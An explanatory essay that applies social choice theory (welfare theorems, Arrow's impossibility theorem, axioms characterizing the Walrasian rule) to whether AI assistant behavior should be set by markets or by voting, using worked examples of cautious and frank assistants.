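# Market equilibrium as a social choice rule for the behavior of AI assistants

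## Choosing AI behavior by market or by vote

An AI assistant is a program, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. Its behavior includes which requests it refuses, how frank or flattering it is about a user's work, how many warnings it adds to a medical answer, and whose side it takes when the user and the company that deployed it want different things. People disagree about how it should behave in each of these cases. A nurse may want drug doses without warnings, while a parent may prefer that the same assistant withhold them.

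Societies can settle disagreements about how AI assistants should behave by voting, or by letting firms offer different products and people buy what they like. So far, companies and their customers have decided most of how assistants behave, with very little decided by vote. Social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into a decision, provides common terms for comparing the two methods.

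### Who decides how an assistant behaves

Three parties share control over an AI assistant's behavior. The provider is the company that trains or offers the model. The operator is a business that builds a product on the model, such as a shop's customer-service chatbot, and adjusts the model's behavior within the provider's limits. The user is whoever types the questions. Anthropic, Claude's provider, calls all three Claude's "principals".

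The provider moves first, in training. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude’s Constitution*, set out Anthropic's intentions for the model's values and behavior, and they write that the document's content directly shapes how Claude behaves. OpenAI's counterpart is a public description of how it wants its models to act, and it contains an explicit ranking of who may overrule whom. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has five levels of authority, and an instruction at a higher level overrides one at a lower level:

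- Root rules come only from OpenAI, and neither operators nor users can change them. Most are prohibitions, for instance on contributing to catastrophic risks or causing direct physical harm.
- System rules also come from OpenAI, which can vary them by product or by the user's age.
- Developer instructions come from operators, whom OpenAI calls developers.
- User instructions come from the person in the conversation.
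- Guidelines are defaults that give way even to a hint. A user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly lifted the guideline against swearing.

An operator's instruction overrides a user's when they conflict. The user often cannot see what the operator has written, and OpenAI acknowledges that operators and users may have different goals. Someone chatting with an airline's assistant may have chosen the airline, but did not choose the model or its instructions.

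OpenAI replaced this text in October 2026, when *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganized the guidance around five values, the first of them faithfulness to human intent. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. Some parts of it did move. For example, the principle that a model should control and disclose the side effects of its actions dropped from root to user level, so users can explicitly override it, though this may change little in practice.

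Customers gained more influence over style. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI retired most of its detailed style guidance and now wants style to adapt to what people prefer. The company still limits flattery. A user may explicitly ask for a one-sided view, but the model should not assume the user wants one based on a guess about what they would like to hear.

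A variant here is a version of an assistant with its own pattern of behavior, such as a stricter or more permissive one. Rival providers train different variants, operators configure more, and users make their own with a line or two of instructions.

### Profiles, rules, efficiency and equilibrium

In a hypothetical village of a hundred households, each household eats one loaf of bread a day. Sixty households prefer white bread and forty prefer rye. A loaf of either kind costs $3 in flour and labor to make.

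A *preference profile* is the full list of everybody's rankings, here a hundred of them. A *social choice rule* takes a preference profile and returns the outcome or outcomes to be chosen. "Give every household the majority's favorite" is such a rule, and for this profile it returns white bread for every household. "Give every household whatever the mayor likes" is a bad rule, but it still counts, because a social choice rule only has to return a result for each profile.

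An outcome is *Pareto efficient* when nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off. White bread for all is not Pareto efficient, at least if households care only about their own loaf. If forty of the loaves were baked as rye instead, at no extra cost, forty households would gain and none would lose.

A *competitive equilibrium* consists of prices and purchases at which everyone buys what they like best within their budget, firms maximize profit, buyers and firms take prices as given, and supply equals demand. In the village, either loaf costs $3, and the bakers sell sixty white loaves and forty rye. No household would rather have the other loaf at that price, no baker would earn more from a different mix, and every loaf is sold. The *market rule* is the social choice rule that returns the outcomes of competitive equilibrium. Economists call it the Walrasian rule, after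 the economist Léon Walras.

Put variants of an assistant in place of loaves and the appeal is plain. A single setting for everyone, strict or permissive, leaves a large group with something it dislikes, while a market can supply both. (The example does flatter the market somewhat, since the villagers could also vote to let each household choose its own bread.)

The village example shows two complications. First, a household that cannot spare $3 goes without bread. This outcome may still be efficient, because feeding that household would take flour and labor from somebody else. The same preference rankings would have produced a different result if the household had more money, so the market rule depends on who owns what as well as on who likes what. Second, a household may object to what its neighbors eat, but it cannot express that objection through its own choice of loaf.

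### Arrow's comparison of votes and markets

Kenneth Arrow wrote in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950) that a capitalist democracy makes its social choices in essentially two ways, by voting on "political" matters and through the market on "economic" ones. He called both "methods of amalgamating the tastes of many individuals" and set them apart from dictatorship and custom, which don't have to reconcile conflicting wills. In his 1951 book, he dropped the distinction between voting and the market for purposes of analysis and treated them as "special cases of the more general category of collective social choice" (quoted in Denis, *The Austrians and the Arrow Impossibility Theorem*, 2017).

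Arrow asked whether either method could give society a consistent ranking of its options, like the one a sensible individual has. Majority voting can fail to do so with only three voters. If one voter ranks the options A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority's preferences form a cycle.

Arrow proved that the problem is general. Suppose people may rank three or more options in any order, and a rule combines their rankings into a consistent social ranking. Suppose also that an option never falls in the social ranking merely because people have come to like it more, and that the social ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two. Then the rule is either dictatorial, meaning that one person's preferences always prevail, or imposed, meaning that the social ranking of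 some pair of options is fixed regardless of what anyone wants. Arrow concluded that no voting system avoids this problem and that the market "does not create a rational social choice" either. "Rational" here means only that the social ranking is complete and has no cycles.

The economist James Buchanan objected in 1954 to pairing markets with voting. He argued that a market never requires people to decide anything collectively, so it is not a form of collective choice. Denis replies that people who pursue their own interests in a market do make a collective decision, without knowing or willing it, and that this decision is the resulting allocation of resources. Denis's reply is stronger, at least for the comparison with voting, because a social choice rule requires a profile and a result but not a shared intention. If millions of separate subscriptions push providers toward more flattering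 assistants, that is a result for the whole public, even if nobody set out to choose it for everyone.

Arrow's pairing nevertheless had little influence on how economists study markets. Peter Hammond's *Competitive Market Mechanisms as Social Choice Procedures* (2004) calls the competitive market a prominent example of a social choice rule but adds that it has "rarely been regarded as such", either by social choice theorists or by economists who study general equilibrium, the theory of how all markets clear together. Hammond also requires less of a rule than Arrow did. Following the economist Amartya Sen, Hammond lets a rule pick outcomes without ranking all the others, as the market rule does. This avoids some of the difficulty raised by Arrow's theorem, but not all of it. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues,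 2024) points out that a similar impossibility holds for rules that name only a winner or a set of acceptable options.

Hammond explains that economists typically define the market rule for a narrower range of settings than voting, namely economies in which every good is private and each person cares only about their own consumption. In such economies, the rule's most obvious virtue is Pareto efficiency.

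### The argument for leaving AI behavior to the market

With these terms in hand, the case against voting on AI behavior runs as follows.

1. Competitive equilibrium is a rule that leads from people's preferences to outcomes.
2. Under stated conditions, the outcomes of that rule are Pareto efficient.
3. The market for AI assistants meets those conditions closely enough.
4. Efficiency, judged by users' own choices, is what a rule for aggregating preferences should deliver.

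Conclusion: there is no need for a vote on AI behavior.

The premise that equilibrium is a rule is nearly true by definition, provided the rule also takes what people own as an input. The premise about efficiency is mathematical and is covered by the welfare theorems, two results that link competitive equilibrium with efficient outcomes. Nearly all the room for dispute is in the other two premises.

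Whether the market for assistants comes close enough to the textbook conditions is an empirical question. Those conditions require that users know what they are choosing, that providers lack the power to set prices and behavior as they please, that assistants do not change the tastes by which users judge them, and that assistants affect only the people who use them. A market that narrowly misses one of these conditions may still be far from efficient.

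Treating efficiency as the right goal is a value judgment, and Arrow gave two reasons to resist it. First, efficiency, which he called a "weaker definition of optimum", leaves too many options open. In his example, society can, under the usual assumptions, abolish a tax on a single commodity and redistribute income so that everybody gains. But many redistributions would do this, each dividing the gains differently, and efficiency offers no way to choose among them. Second, Arrow saw no reason for society to consider only changes that hurt nobody, unless it regards the status quo as sacred.

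The other reason concerns which preferences count. Arrow separated a person's *tastes*, which rank outcomes by what that person directly consumes, from their *values*, which add general standards such as fairness. The line is blurry, since someone can enjoy a neighbor's well-kept lawn much as they enjoy their own, yet in a free market that enjoyment has no direct effect on the neighbor's lawn. Arrow thought that values were what mattered for the social good and that the market reflects only tastes. Someone may happily use a blunt, permissive assistant and still believe that assistants in general should be gentler with teenagers. Their subscription reflects the taste for bluntness but not the belief. A defender of the market can reasonably answer that other people's assistants are none of this person's business. But as Arrow insisted, deciding which preferences are relevant is itself a value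 judgment, so the defender has to argue for it and cannot derive it from economics.

If a premise of the argument fails, there is one less reason to think a vote is unnecessary, but it does not follow that voting would do better. Voting has its own defects. The best known is the majority cycle, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Companies have published arguments similar to parts of this one. In the 2025 edition of its *Model Spec*, OpenAI wrote that it gives operators broad latitude because it trusts that those who impose overly restrictive rules on users "will be less competitive in an open market". In November 2026, OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* that competition "gives people choice" and helps prevent a concentration of power.

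Neither statement gives the whole position. The root rules bind every operator regardless of market demand, and Altman and Brockman also want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Elsewhere, the company's language could fit either method. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) expresses hope for AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape", which they might do by subscribing or by voting.

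Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers who train models on human judgments should explicitly use social choice theory to decide whose judgments to collect, in what form, and how to combine them. They expect this to make the system fairer and more widely accepted. They acknowledge that the theory does not supply a single right method. In one of their examples, 23 voters rank three options, and three well-known voting methods produce three different winners from the same ballots.

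In deciding who gets a say, Conitzer and colleagues start with everyone an AI system will affect. They suggest that dedicated representatives might speak for those who cannot easily state their preferences, such as small children. Under the market rule, people have a say only as buyers, and those with more to spend have more say.

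## What the welfare theorems prove and what they assume

The mathematical part of the case against voting on AI behavior comes from the two welfare theorems. The first shows that, under some assumptions, a competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient. The second is a converse, from efficiency to equilibrium, and needs considerably more assumptions.

A small invented market can illustrate both welfare theorems. It has a cautious assistant and a frank one, each with one unit of capacity that buyers can divide in any proportion, like hours on a machine. Ana has a budget of 3 and Ben has a budget of 1, and money is useful only for buying capacity. Each buyer splits their budget the same way whatever the prices are. Ana spends two thirds on the cautious assistant and one third on the frank one, while Ben spends one quarter on the cautious assistant and three quarters on the frank one.

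Spending on the cautious assistant is therefore 2 + 0.25 = 2.25, and spending on the frank one is 1 + 0.75 = 1.75. Since there is one unit of each, these totals are the prices at which supply equals demand. Ana gets 2/2.25 of the cautious assistant, about 89%, and 1/1.75 of the frank one, about 57%. Ben gets the remaining 11% and 43%.

### From equilibrium to efficiency

The first welfare theorem is that every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient if everyone's preferences are locally nonsatiated. A person's preferences are *locally nonsatiated* if, whatever the person has, they would prefer some slight change to it. Hammond proves this version in four steps for an economy with finitely many people and goods, in which people care only about their own consumption.

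1. Anything a person prefers to their equilibrium purchase costs more than their budget. Otherwise they would have bought it.
2. Anything they like equally well costs at least their whole budget. If it cost less, local nonsatiation means that they could have afforded something slightly different and better.
3. Suppose another outcome made someone better off and nobody worse off. Adding up everyone's purchases, it would cost more than all budgets together.
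4. All budgets together equal the value of what the economy produces, and firms have already chosen the most valuable production at these prices. So the economy cannot supply the outcome in step 3.

In the example, anything Ana prefers costs more than 3 and anything Ben prefers costs more than 1, so an improvement for both would cost more than 4. But all the capacity in the market is worth 2.25 + 1.75 = 4.

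Without local nonsatiation, the proof still shows that no other outcome is better for everyone at once, but full efficiency can fail. Hammond (1997), in *The Efficiency Theorems and Market Failure*, gives an example with two people and a single good. One person has more than they can use, while the other always wants more. The existing allocation can be an equilibrium, even though giving the surplus to the second person would help them and hurt nobody.

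The proof also assumes that an equilibrium exists, and one may not. Suppose an assistant can serve only one buyer, and Ana and Ben each have 2 to spend on it. At any price up to 2 both want it, and above 2 neither can pay, so no price balances supply and demand. With indivisible goods like this, finding out whether an equilibrium exists can be very hard. Xu, Yang and Villa-Renteria (2021) note in *Matching Markets* that the problem is NP-hard with just three buyers, meaning that nobody knows an efficient method that always works.

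The theorem also doesn't show that prices will reach an equilibrium when one exists. Walras conjectured in 1874 that they would if the price of each good rose when demand exceeded supply and fell when supply exceeded demand. *A Consumer-Theoretic Characterization of Fisher Market Equilibria* (Goktas, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald, 2021) recounts how the economist Herbert Scarf constructed an economy in which this process never settles. Later researchers proved that it does settle in several simpler kinds of market, including the kind Ana and Ben are in.

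### From efficiency back to equilibrium

The second welfare theorem shows that any Pareto efficient outcome is a competitive equilibrium for some prices and lump-sum transfers, provided that preferences are locally nonsatiated, continuous and convex, and production is convex. A *lump-sum transfer* is a payment or tax whose size does not depend on anything the person does. Hammond's exact version also requires that the economy be able to absorb or give up a little of every good, and that the outcome not be so lopsided that one group could gain nothing from what everyone else has.

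In the example, a transfer of 1 from Ana to Ben leaves each with a budget of 2. The price of the cautious assistant falls to 1.83 and that of the frank one rises to 2.17. Ana now gets 73% of the cautious assistant and 31% of the frank one, and Ben gets 27% and 69%. Both this outcome and the original are efficient. The efficient outcomes for these two people form a curve, and each division of the money leads the market to a different point on it, which is why the theorem needs transfers.

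Arrow explains in *The Organization of Economic Activity* (1969) that a buyer with convex preferences never finds the average of two bundles worse than both of them. A school that would accept either of two kinds of assistant, but wants the same kind in every classroom, would violate this because it would find a mix worse than either kind alone. For firms, convexity means that if two production plans are feasible, so is the plan halfway between them.

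The proof of the second welfare theorem relies on convexity to find prices. At an efficient outcome, the combinations of goods that would make everyone better off do not overlap with those the economy can produce. If both sets are convex, a flat surface fits between them, and its slope gives the prices. If either set has a dent, there may be no such surface.

Hammond (1997) uses a fixed cost to illustrate a dent. Suppose, for example, that a provider needs 100 hours of labor to train an assistant, and then one more hour for each unit of service. Suppose also that the best outcome for customers is 200 units, which takes 300 hours in all. Customers will choose that amount only if the price of a unit is one hour's wages, because an extra unit takes one hour to produce. At that price, the provider earns 200 hours' wages and pays out 300, so it would do better to shut down. No competitive prices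 will therefore sustain this outcome, even though it is efficient.

Arrow argued that small departures from convexity hardly matter, because they average out across a large economy. But a competitive equilibrium cannot exist when economies of scale are large relative to the whole economy. Leading AI models may be an example, because they are expensive to build and cheap to copy.

Arrow thought the case for the price system was strongest when the second theorem's assumptions hold, because any complaint about the market is then a complaint about who has how much money. Lump-sum transfers would fix the distribution, but they are also hard to design. If the tax depends on something people can change, they will change it to pay less. Hammond, in *History*, considers a government that sets ideal transfers period by period, and finds that people still foresee how their current investments will affect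 their later transfers. Even with the right transfers, a market may have several equilibria and settle on a worse one.

In practice, the market rule for AI assistants works with the budgets people already have, because nobody is likely to redistribute income over traits such as an assistant's frankness.

### What the market maximizes

Efficiency does not determine whose interests an outcome favors. In markets like Ana and Ben's, we can state exactly how the market weights each person's interests. This result grew out of work on horse racing by Eisenberg and Gale, who showed in 1959 that the final odds at a racetrack are in some sense a consensus of the bettors' own odds, weighted by the size of their bets.

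In a market with fixed budgets and supplies, the counterpart to that consensus is a welfare function, a formula that scores every possible outcome. An outcome's score is the sum of each person's budget times the logarithm of their utility, and the competitive equilibrium is the outcome with the highest score. Goktas and colleagues give the result for all continuous, concave and homogeneous utilities. *Concave* means that people like mixtures at least as well as the average of their parts, and *homogeneous* means that twice as much of everything gives twice the utility.

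People who always spend fixed fractions of their budget have utilities of this kind, which economists call Cobb–Douglas:

- Ana's utility = (share of cautious)^(2/3) × (share of frank)^(1/3)
- Ben's utility = (share of cautious)^(1/4) × (share of frank)^(3/4)

The market's implicit welfare function is then 3 log(Ana's utility) + 1 log(Ben's utility). If Ana gets a share *a* of the cautious assistant and *b* of the frank one, and Ben gets the rest, this works out as

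2 log *a* + log *b* + ¼ log(1 − *a*) + ¾ log(1 − *b*).

At the maximum, a tiny shift of capacity from Ben to Ana must leave the total unchanged. For the cautious assistant, this means 2/*a* = 0.25/(1 − *a*), so *a* = 2/2.25, or 89%. For the frank one, 1/*b* = 0.75/(1 − *b*), so *b* = 1/1.75, or 57%. These are the market shares. The values of 2/*a* and 1/*b*, 2.25 and 1.75, are also the market prices, so a price in this market is the rate at which extra capacity would raise the score.

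With equal budgets, both weights become 2. The same calculation gives Ana 8/11 of the cautious assistant and 4/13 of the frank one, the 73% and 31% found above. The table lists scores for both market outcomes and two simple alternatives, using natural logarithms. The scores are negative because the utilities are below 1, and a score closer to zero is better.

| Outcome | Ana's utility | Ben's utility | Score with weights 3 and 1 | Score with weights 2 and 2 |
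|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market, budgets 3 and 1 | 0.77 | 0.31 | −1.98 | −2.90 |
| Ana gets 75% of each assistant, Ben 25% | 0.75 | 0.25 | −2.25 | −3.35 |
| Market, equal budgets | 0.55 | 0.55 | −2.42 | −2.41 |
| Each gets half of each assistant | 0.50 | 0.50 | −2.77 | −2.77 |

Each market outcome ranks highest under its own weights. Ana and Ben also both do better under each market outcome than under the matching proportional split, because each gains by specializing in the assistant they like more.

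Xu and colleagues derive the form of this welfare function from two requirements. First, doubling all of Ana's utility numbers should change nothing, since it does not change what she would buy. The logarithm meets this requirement because the doubling adds the same constant to every outcome's score. Second, if three people who share Ana's tastes and have a budget of 1 each replace her, they should together buy what she would have bought with her budget of 3. Ana's utility therefore gets three times the weight of Ben's, whose budget is 1, so a 1% gain in hers counts for as much as a 3% gain in his.

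Budgets can also affect which assistants get built. Suppose providers could convert capacity from one kind to the other at no cost. Both prices would settle at 2, and with the original budgets providers would build 1.125 units of the cautious assistant and 0.875 of the frank one. With equal budgets and the same tastes, they would build 0.92 units of the cautious assistant and 1.08 of the frank one.

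Whether it is right to weight people by money depends on why their budgets differ. If Ana spends more on assistants because she cares more about them, the market reflects a strength of preference that a simple vote would miss. If she spends more because she is richer, it is hard to see why her taste for caution should count three times as much as Ben's taste for frankness. Real budgets differ for both reasons. Arrow held in 1969 that the theorems give people no reason to accept market results unless they already accept the distribution of income.

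### The conditions, stated and unstated

The first theorem looks undemanding because most of its conditions sit in the definitions. Three of them are explicit in the formal statement, or in the terms it uses:

- *Local nonsatiation.* This is a mild condition when some good is always worth having more of.
- *Price-taking.* Buyers and firms treat prices as beyond their control.
- *A market for everything people care about.* Nothing affects a person's welfare except what that person buys at a known price.

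Price-taking is plausible only for traders who are small relative to the market. If Ana really were a single buyer with three quarters of all the money, she could gain by shifting some spending to the frank assistant, because her own demand raises the cautious one's price. If Ben still spends 0.25 on the cautious assistant and 0.75 on the frank one, her best split is about 1.43 and 1.57. She then gets 85% of the cautious assistant and 68% of the frank one, which she prefers to her original shares, and Ben gets 15% and 32%. This outcome is inefficient, because both would gain if Ben traded three percentage points of the cautious assistant for three of Ana's frank one.

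Arrow called the requirement that everything have a market the "universality of markets". This requirement fails if Ana cares how frank Ben's assistant is. In principle, one could meet it by treating "Ben's use of the frank assistant, as it affects Ana" as a good with its own price. With two people and two assistants, that makes eight goods, and the theorem would apply to all eight. But each good would have one buyer and one seller, so neither would have reason to take its price as given, which the theorem also requires. Most deals about the future have no market either. For example, a subscriber cannot buy a guarantee today of how an assistant will behave in two years.

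Blaug, in *The Fundamental Theorems of Modern Welfare Economics, Historically Contemplated*, also lists economies of scale among the exceptions to the first theorem. The proof does not use convexity, so economies of scale do not invalidate it, but large ones leave no competitive equilibrium for the theorem to apply to.

Other conditions are harder to spot because the setup builds them in. One is that buyers know what they are buying, since the proof assumes they get what they think they are choosing. Similarly, Arrow noted that the definition of equilibrium implicitly assumes that everyone can know all prices. People can still be uncertain about the future, and even disagree about the odds. If they can trade contracts whose payouts depend on what happens, the equilibrium is still efficient by their own expectations. A more serious problem arises when one side of a deal knows something that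 the other does not.

The theorem also assumes that preferences are given in advance. It uses each person's ranking twice, first to predict what they buy and then to judge how well off they are. If using an assistant changed Ana's ranking, she might be better off by her new ranking and worse off by her old one, and the theorem provides no basis for choosing between them.

Even fixed preferences may be a poor guide to what is good for someone. Economists use the term consumer sovereignty for treating preferences as the measure of welfare. Hammond insists that this is an ethical judgment and should not pass without comment. Most governments reject it in some cases, as when they ban narcotics or make children go to school.

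### When some of the conditions fail

The conditions are sufficient for efficiency but not necessary. Suppose a household in the bread village would pay up to 50 cents to have rye instead of white, and one neighbor would pay up to 10 cents to be rid of the smell of rye. The neighbor's discomfort has no price, so the theorem does not apply. The outcome is still efficient, because the neighbor would not pay the household enough to make it switch. If there were ten such neighbors, they would together pay up to a dollar, and the outcome would no longer be efficient.

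A failed condition does not prove that a market is inefficient. Correcting a failed condition also may not improve the outcome. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956) that if one of the conditions for the best outcome cannot be met, the best remaining option may involve departing from other conditions as well.

For example, suppose an assistant costs $5 per user to run, and each user's activity, perhaps sending spam, costs other people $4. There are 15 million potential users, whose valuations of the assistant are spread evenly from $0 to $15. Ideally, only the 6 million who value it at more than $9 would use it, for a net benefit of $18 million.

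A monopolist would maximize profit by charging $10. The 5 million people who value the assistant at more than that would buy it, and the net benefit would be $17.5 million. Competition would push the price down to $5, and 10 million people would buy. But many of them value the assistant at less than its full cost of $9, so the net benefit would fall to $10 million. Removing only the monopoly reduces the net benefit because the monopoly's higher price largely offsets the cost of spam, which the competitive price leaves out.

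If the spam cost $1 per user instead, the monopoly would yield $32.5 million and competition $40 million, so breaking up the monopoly would help. Lipsey (2012) makes the general point in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory* that the effect of a policy change on welfare varies with its context.

Economists disagree about how discouraging this is. Yew-Kwang Ng argued that when neither the best nor the second-best outcome is achievable, satisfying the ideal conditions one at a time is a good policy under quite general circumstances. Lipsey disputes this. Another response is to measure the remaining distortions and account for them. *Second‐Best Theory* (2017) credits Arnold Harberger's approach to cost–benefit analysis with bringing this method into the evaluation of public programs.

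The theorem may also apply beyond markets. *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* extends it to the choice of normative principles, which suggests that when one ideal can't be reached, coming closer to the others is not always an improvement.

This makes it risky to judge the market for AI assistants by how many of the conditions it meets. More competition between providers helps users if they can tell which assistant serves them well, but if they can't, providers may compete on whatever users mistake for quality.

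## Axioms that single out the market rule

Efficiency alone does not single out the market rule, because many efficient outcomes are not equilibria for the budgets people have. Social choice theorists have therefore looked for lists of *axioms*, or conditions on a rule, that only the market rule satisfies in full. Anyone who rejects the market rule must then reject at least one axiom on each such list.

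### Efficiency, gains from trade and local independence

Nagahisa and Suh (1995), in *A characterization of the Walras rule*, found one of the shortest such lists. Their theorem, as Hammond states it, concerns people who start with some goods and may exchange them. A social choice rule is then the market rule if and only if it meets these conditions:

- It is Pareto efficient.
- It leaves nobody worse off than they would be without trade.
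- It is *locally independent*, meaning that whether it chooses an outcome depends only on people's rates of exchange at that outcome.

A person's rate of exchange between two goods, which economists call the marginal rate of substitution, is how much of one good they would give up for a little more of the other. The theorem requires smooth preferences, so that each person has exactly one such rate at each point. It also requires that preferences be convex, that people always want more of everything, and that nobody prefers a bundle missing any good to a bundle with some of every good.

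Suppose Ana owns three quarters of each assistant's capacity and Ben owns the rest. This gives them the same 3-to-1 budgets as before and the same equilibrium, in which Ana has 89% of the cautious assistant and 57% of the frank one. At that point, each would give up about 1.29 percentage points of the frank assistant for one more point of the cautious one, which matches the ratio of the prices. Under local independence, nothing else about their tastes matters. Even if Ana came to dread having only 10% of the cautious assistant, the rule would have to choose the same outcome as long as her rate at the equilibrium stayed at 1.29.

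In another efficient outcome, Ana has 90% of the cautious assistant and 60% of the frank one, and Ben has the other 10% and 40%. Both prefer this to their starting shares, so the first two axioms do not exclude it. Both would also trade 4 points of the frank assistant for 3 of the cautious one, so we can value a point of the cautious assistant at 4 and a point of the frank one at 3. The value of Ben's shares then falls from 25 × 4 + 25 × 3 = 175 to 10 × 4 + 40 × 3 = 160, a loss he accepts because he likes the new mix better.

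We can replace Ben with someone who has the same rate of exchange at this outcome, but who would trade the two assistants at nearly that rate at any other outcome too. This new Ben cares almost entirely about the total, so he would rather have kept his 175. If the rule chose this outcome for the original Ben, local independence would require it to choose the same outcome for the new Ben, and trade would leave him worse off. A rule that satisfies all the axioms therefore cannot choose this outcome for the original Ben.

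The same argument excludes any efficient outcome that leaves someone with less value than they started with. Anyone's gain in value must come from someone else's loss, so in the remaining efficient outcomes everyone ends with the value they started with. These outcomes are the competitive equilibria.

The axioms also require a rule to choose every equilibrium. For any equilibrium, we can replace the original people with people who have Cobb–Douglas preferences and the same rates of exchange at that equilibrium. It is the only equilibrium for the new people, so the rule must choose it for them. By local independence, the rule must also choose it for the original people.

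Local independence resembles an axiom in Arrow's theorem, the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which requires the social ranking of two options to depend only on how people rank those two. Arrow used a voting method common in clubs to show what this excludes. Three voters rank four candidates, who get 4 points for a first place, 3 for a second, 2 for a third and 1 for a fourth. Two voters rank them x, y, z, w, and the other z, w, x, y. Candidate x beats z by 10 points to 8. But if y drops out and the places are worth 3, 2 and 1, x and z tie at 7, even though no voter has changed how they rank x and z.

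Hammond calls local independence a local version of Arrow's axiom, but it lets a rule use rates of exchange, which compare an outcome with others very close to it. Arrow's axiom would count those comparisons as irrelevant. Local independence also governs which outcomes a rule chooses, while Arrow's axiom, as stated here, governs how a rule ranks them.

### Equal budgets and envy

An outcome is *envy-free* if nobody would rather have someone else's bundle. Nagahisa and Suh also proved that a rule is the market rule with equal budgets if and only if it is Pareto efficient, envy-free and locally independent. With budgets of 3 and 1, Ben envies Ana, who has more of both assistants. With equal budgets, each could have afforded the other's bundle, so neither envies the other.

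The two theorems differ in a single axiom, which introduces the existing distribution of wealth. Anyone who defends the market with its current budgets must hold that nobody should end up worse off than they would be with what they now own.

Nagahisa (2019), in *The resource allocation problems with interpersonal comparisons of welfare*, studied a rule that ignores who owns what. It accepts every equilibrium that can result from reassigning the starting bundles among people. For Ana and Ben, it accepts both the usual outcome and the one in which Ben owns the three quarters, which leaves Ana with 47% of the cautious assistant and 13% of the frank one. Nagahisa compares this to choosing behind the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, where people don't know their own position in society. Nagahisa expects that people who do know what they own would favor the ordinary market rule.

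### Monotonicity

Some older results rely on Maskin monotonicity, an axiom named after the economist Eric Maskin. A rule is *Maskin monotonic* if it keeps choosing an outcome whenever people's preferences change without any alternative overtaking that outcome in anyone's ranking. When preferences are smooth, such a change doesn't alter anyone's rates of exchange at the outcome, so every locally independent rule is also Maskin monotonic.

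Gevers (1986), in *Walrasian social choice*, combined a weak form of monotonicity with individual rationality, roughly that nobody loses by taking part, and a requirement that a rule not discriminate between outcomes that everyone finds equally good. Gevers found that any rule satisfying all three axioms accepts every competitive equilibrium, though it may also accept other outcomes. The market rule is therefore the most selective rule that satisfies them.

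Nagahisa (1994) amended Gevers's result and proved, in *A Necessary and Sufficient Condition for Walrasian Social Choice*, that only the market rule satisfies a stronger list of axioms. Among other things, the list requires that no group could do better by trading only among themselves.

Monotonicity matters in practice because a planner can't look up people's preferences, and can only set up a procedure, or game, and see how people play it. Hammond notes that, with three or more people, monotonicity is both necessary and sufficient for designing a game whose Nash equilibria give exactly the market outcomes. (In a Nash equilibrium, nobody can gain by changing only their own move.) *Reduced-Form Implementation* (Miyagawa, 2002) uses a broader notion of a procedure, which includes both the market and majority voting, and shows that monotonicity is necessary and sufficient for these procedures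 too.

### Does the market escape Arrow's theorem?

Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that no way of ranking three or more options for society meets all of his conditions if people may order the options however they like. In the two-person case, the conditions imply that if both people prefer one option to another, so does society. Suppose that Ana prefers x to y, Ben prefers y to x, and the social ranking follows Ana. Let Ana rank the options x, y, z and Ben rank them y, z, x. Society puts x above y by assumption, and y above z because both people agree, so it must put x above z. Only Ana prefers x to z, so she has prevailed on a second pair. Repeating this step for the other pairs shows that she is a dictator.

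To avoid a dictator, society must therefore rank two options equally whenever Ana and Ben disagree about them. Suppose Ana ranks the options x, y, z and Ben ranks them z, x, y. They disagree about x and z, and about y and z, so society must rank all three equally. But both prefer x to y, so society must also rank x above y, which is a contradiction.

The theorem holds even if people care only about their own consumption, as long as there is more than one good. In Arrow's example, two people divide ten units of each of two goods. He compares three divisions, in which one person gets 5 and 1, 4 and 2, or 3 and 3 units of the two goods, and the other gets the rest. No division gives either person more of both goods than another division does, so each person might rank the three in any order.

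Some economists nevertheless treat the theorem as a result about politics. Boettke and Leeson write in *Hayek, Arrow, and the Problems of Democratic Decision-Making* that Arrow demonstrated that voting fails to produce rational social choices. In *Social Choice, Democracy, and Free Markets*, Buchanan (1954) rejected the search for any social ranking. He wrote that voting and the market both come from a philosophy of individualism "which presumes no social utility" (quoted in DBx 2017, *Quotation of the Day*).

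The theorem doesn't apply to the market rule, but only because the rule picks outcomes without ranking them. If we turned it into a ranking by putting the equilibria at the top and tying everything else below them, Ana and Ben's starting shares would tie with the earlier 90%–60% outcome, even though both of them prefer that outcome.

Fleurbaey, Suzumura and Tadenuma (2002), in *Arrovian Aggregation in Economic Environments*, relaxed Arrow's independence axiom so that a ranking of two outcomes could also use everyone's rates of exchange at both. They found that any such ranking that respects unanimous preferences is still dictatorial. So rates of exchange are enough to choose an outcome fairly but not to rank outcomes fairly.

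Fleurbaey and colleagues did find an acceptable ranking by using more information. They choose a reference bundle, such as the whole supply, and find the fraction of it that each person would like exactly as much as what they have. They then rank outcomes by the lowest fraction. With the two assistants' whole capacity as the reference, these fractions are Ana's and Ben's utilities in the earlier table. The lowest is 0.31 in the original market (budgets of 3 and 1), 0.50 if each gets half of everything, and 0.55 in the market with equal budgets. This ranking therefore puts the original market outcome below an even split. However, someone has to choose the reference bundle and find out how people feel about amounts they have never had.

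The market rule does not settle such comparisons. A regulator choosing between two imperfect policies on when assistants should refuse requests would need another way to rank the policies.

### Manipulation in small and large markets

A rule is *strategy-proof* if nobody ever gains by acting as though they had different preferences. The market rule is not strategy-proof when there are few traders. For example, Ana can shift some of her spending to the frank assistant, as someone with other tastes would, and gain as much as she would from having 2.8% more of both assistants.

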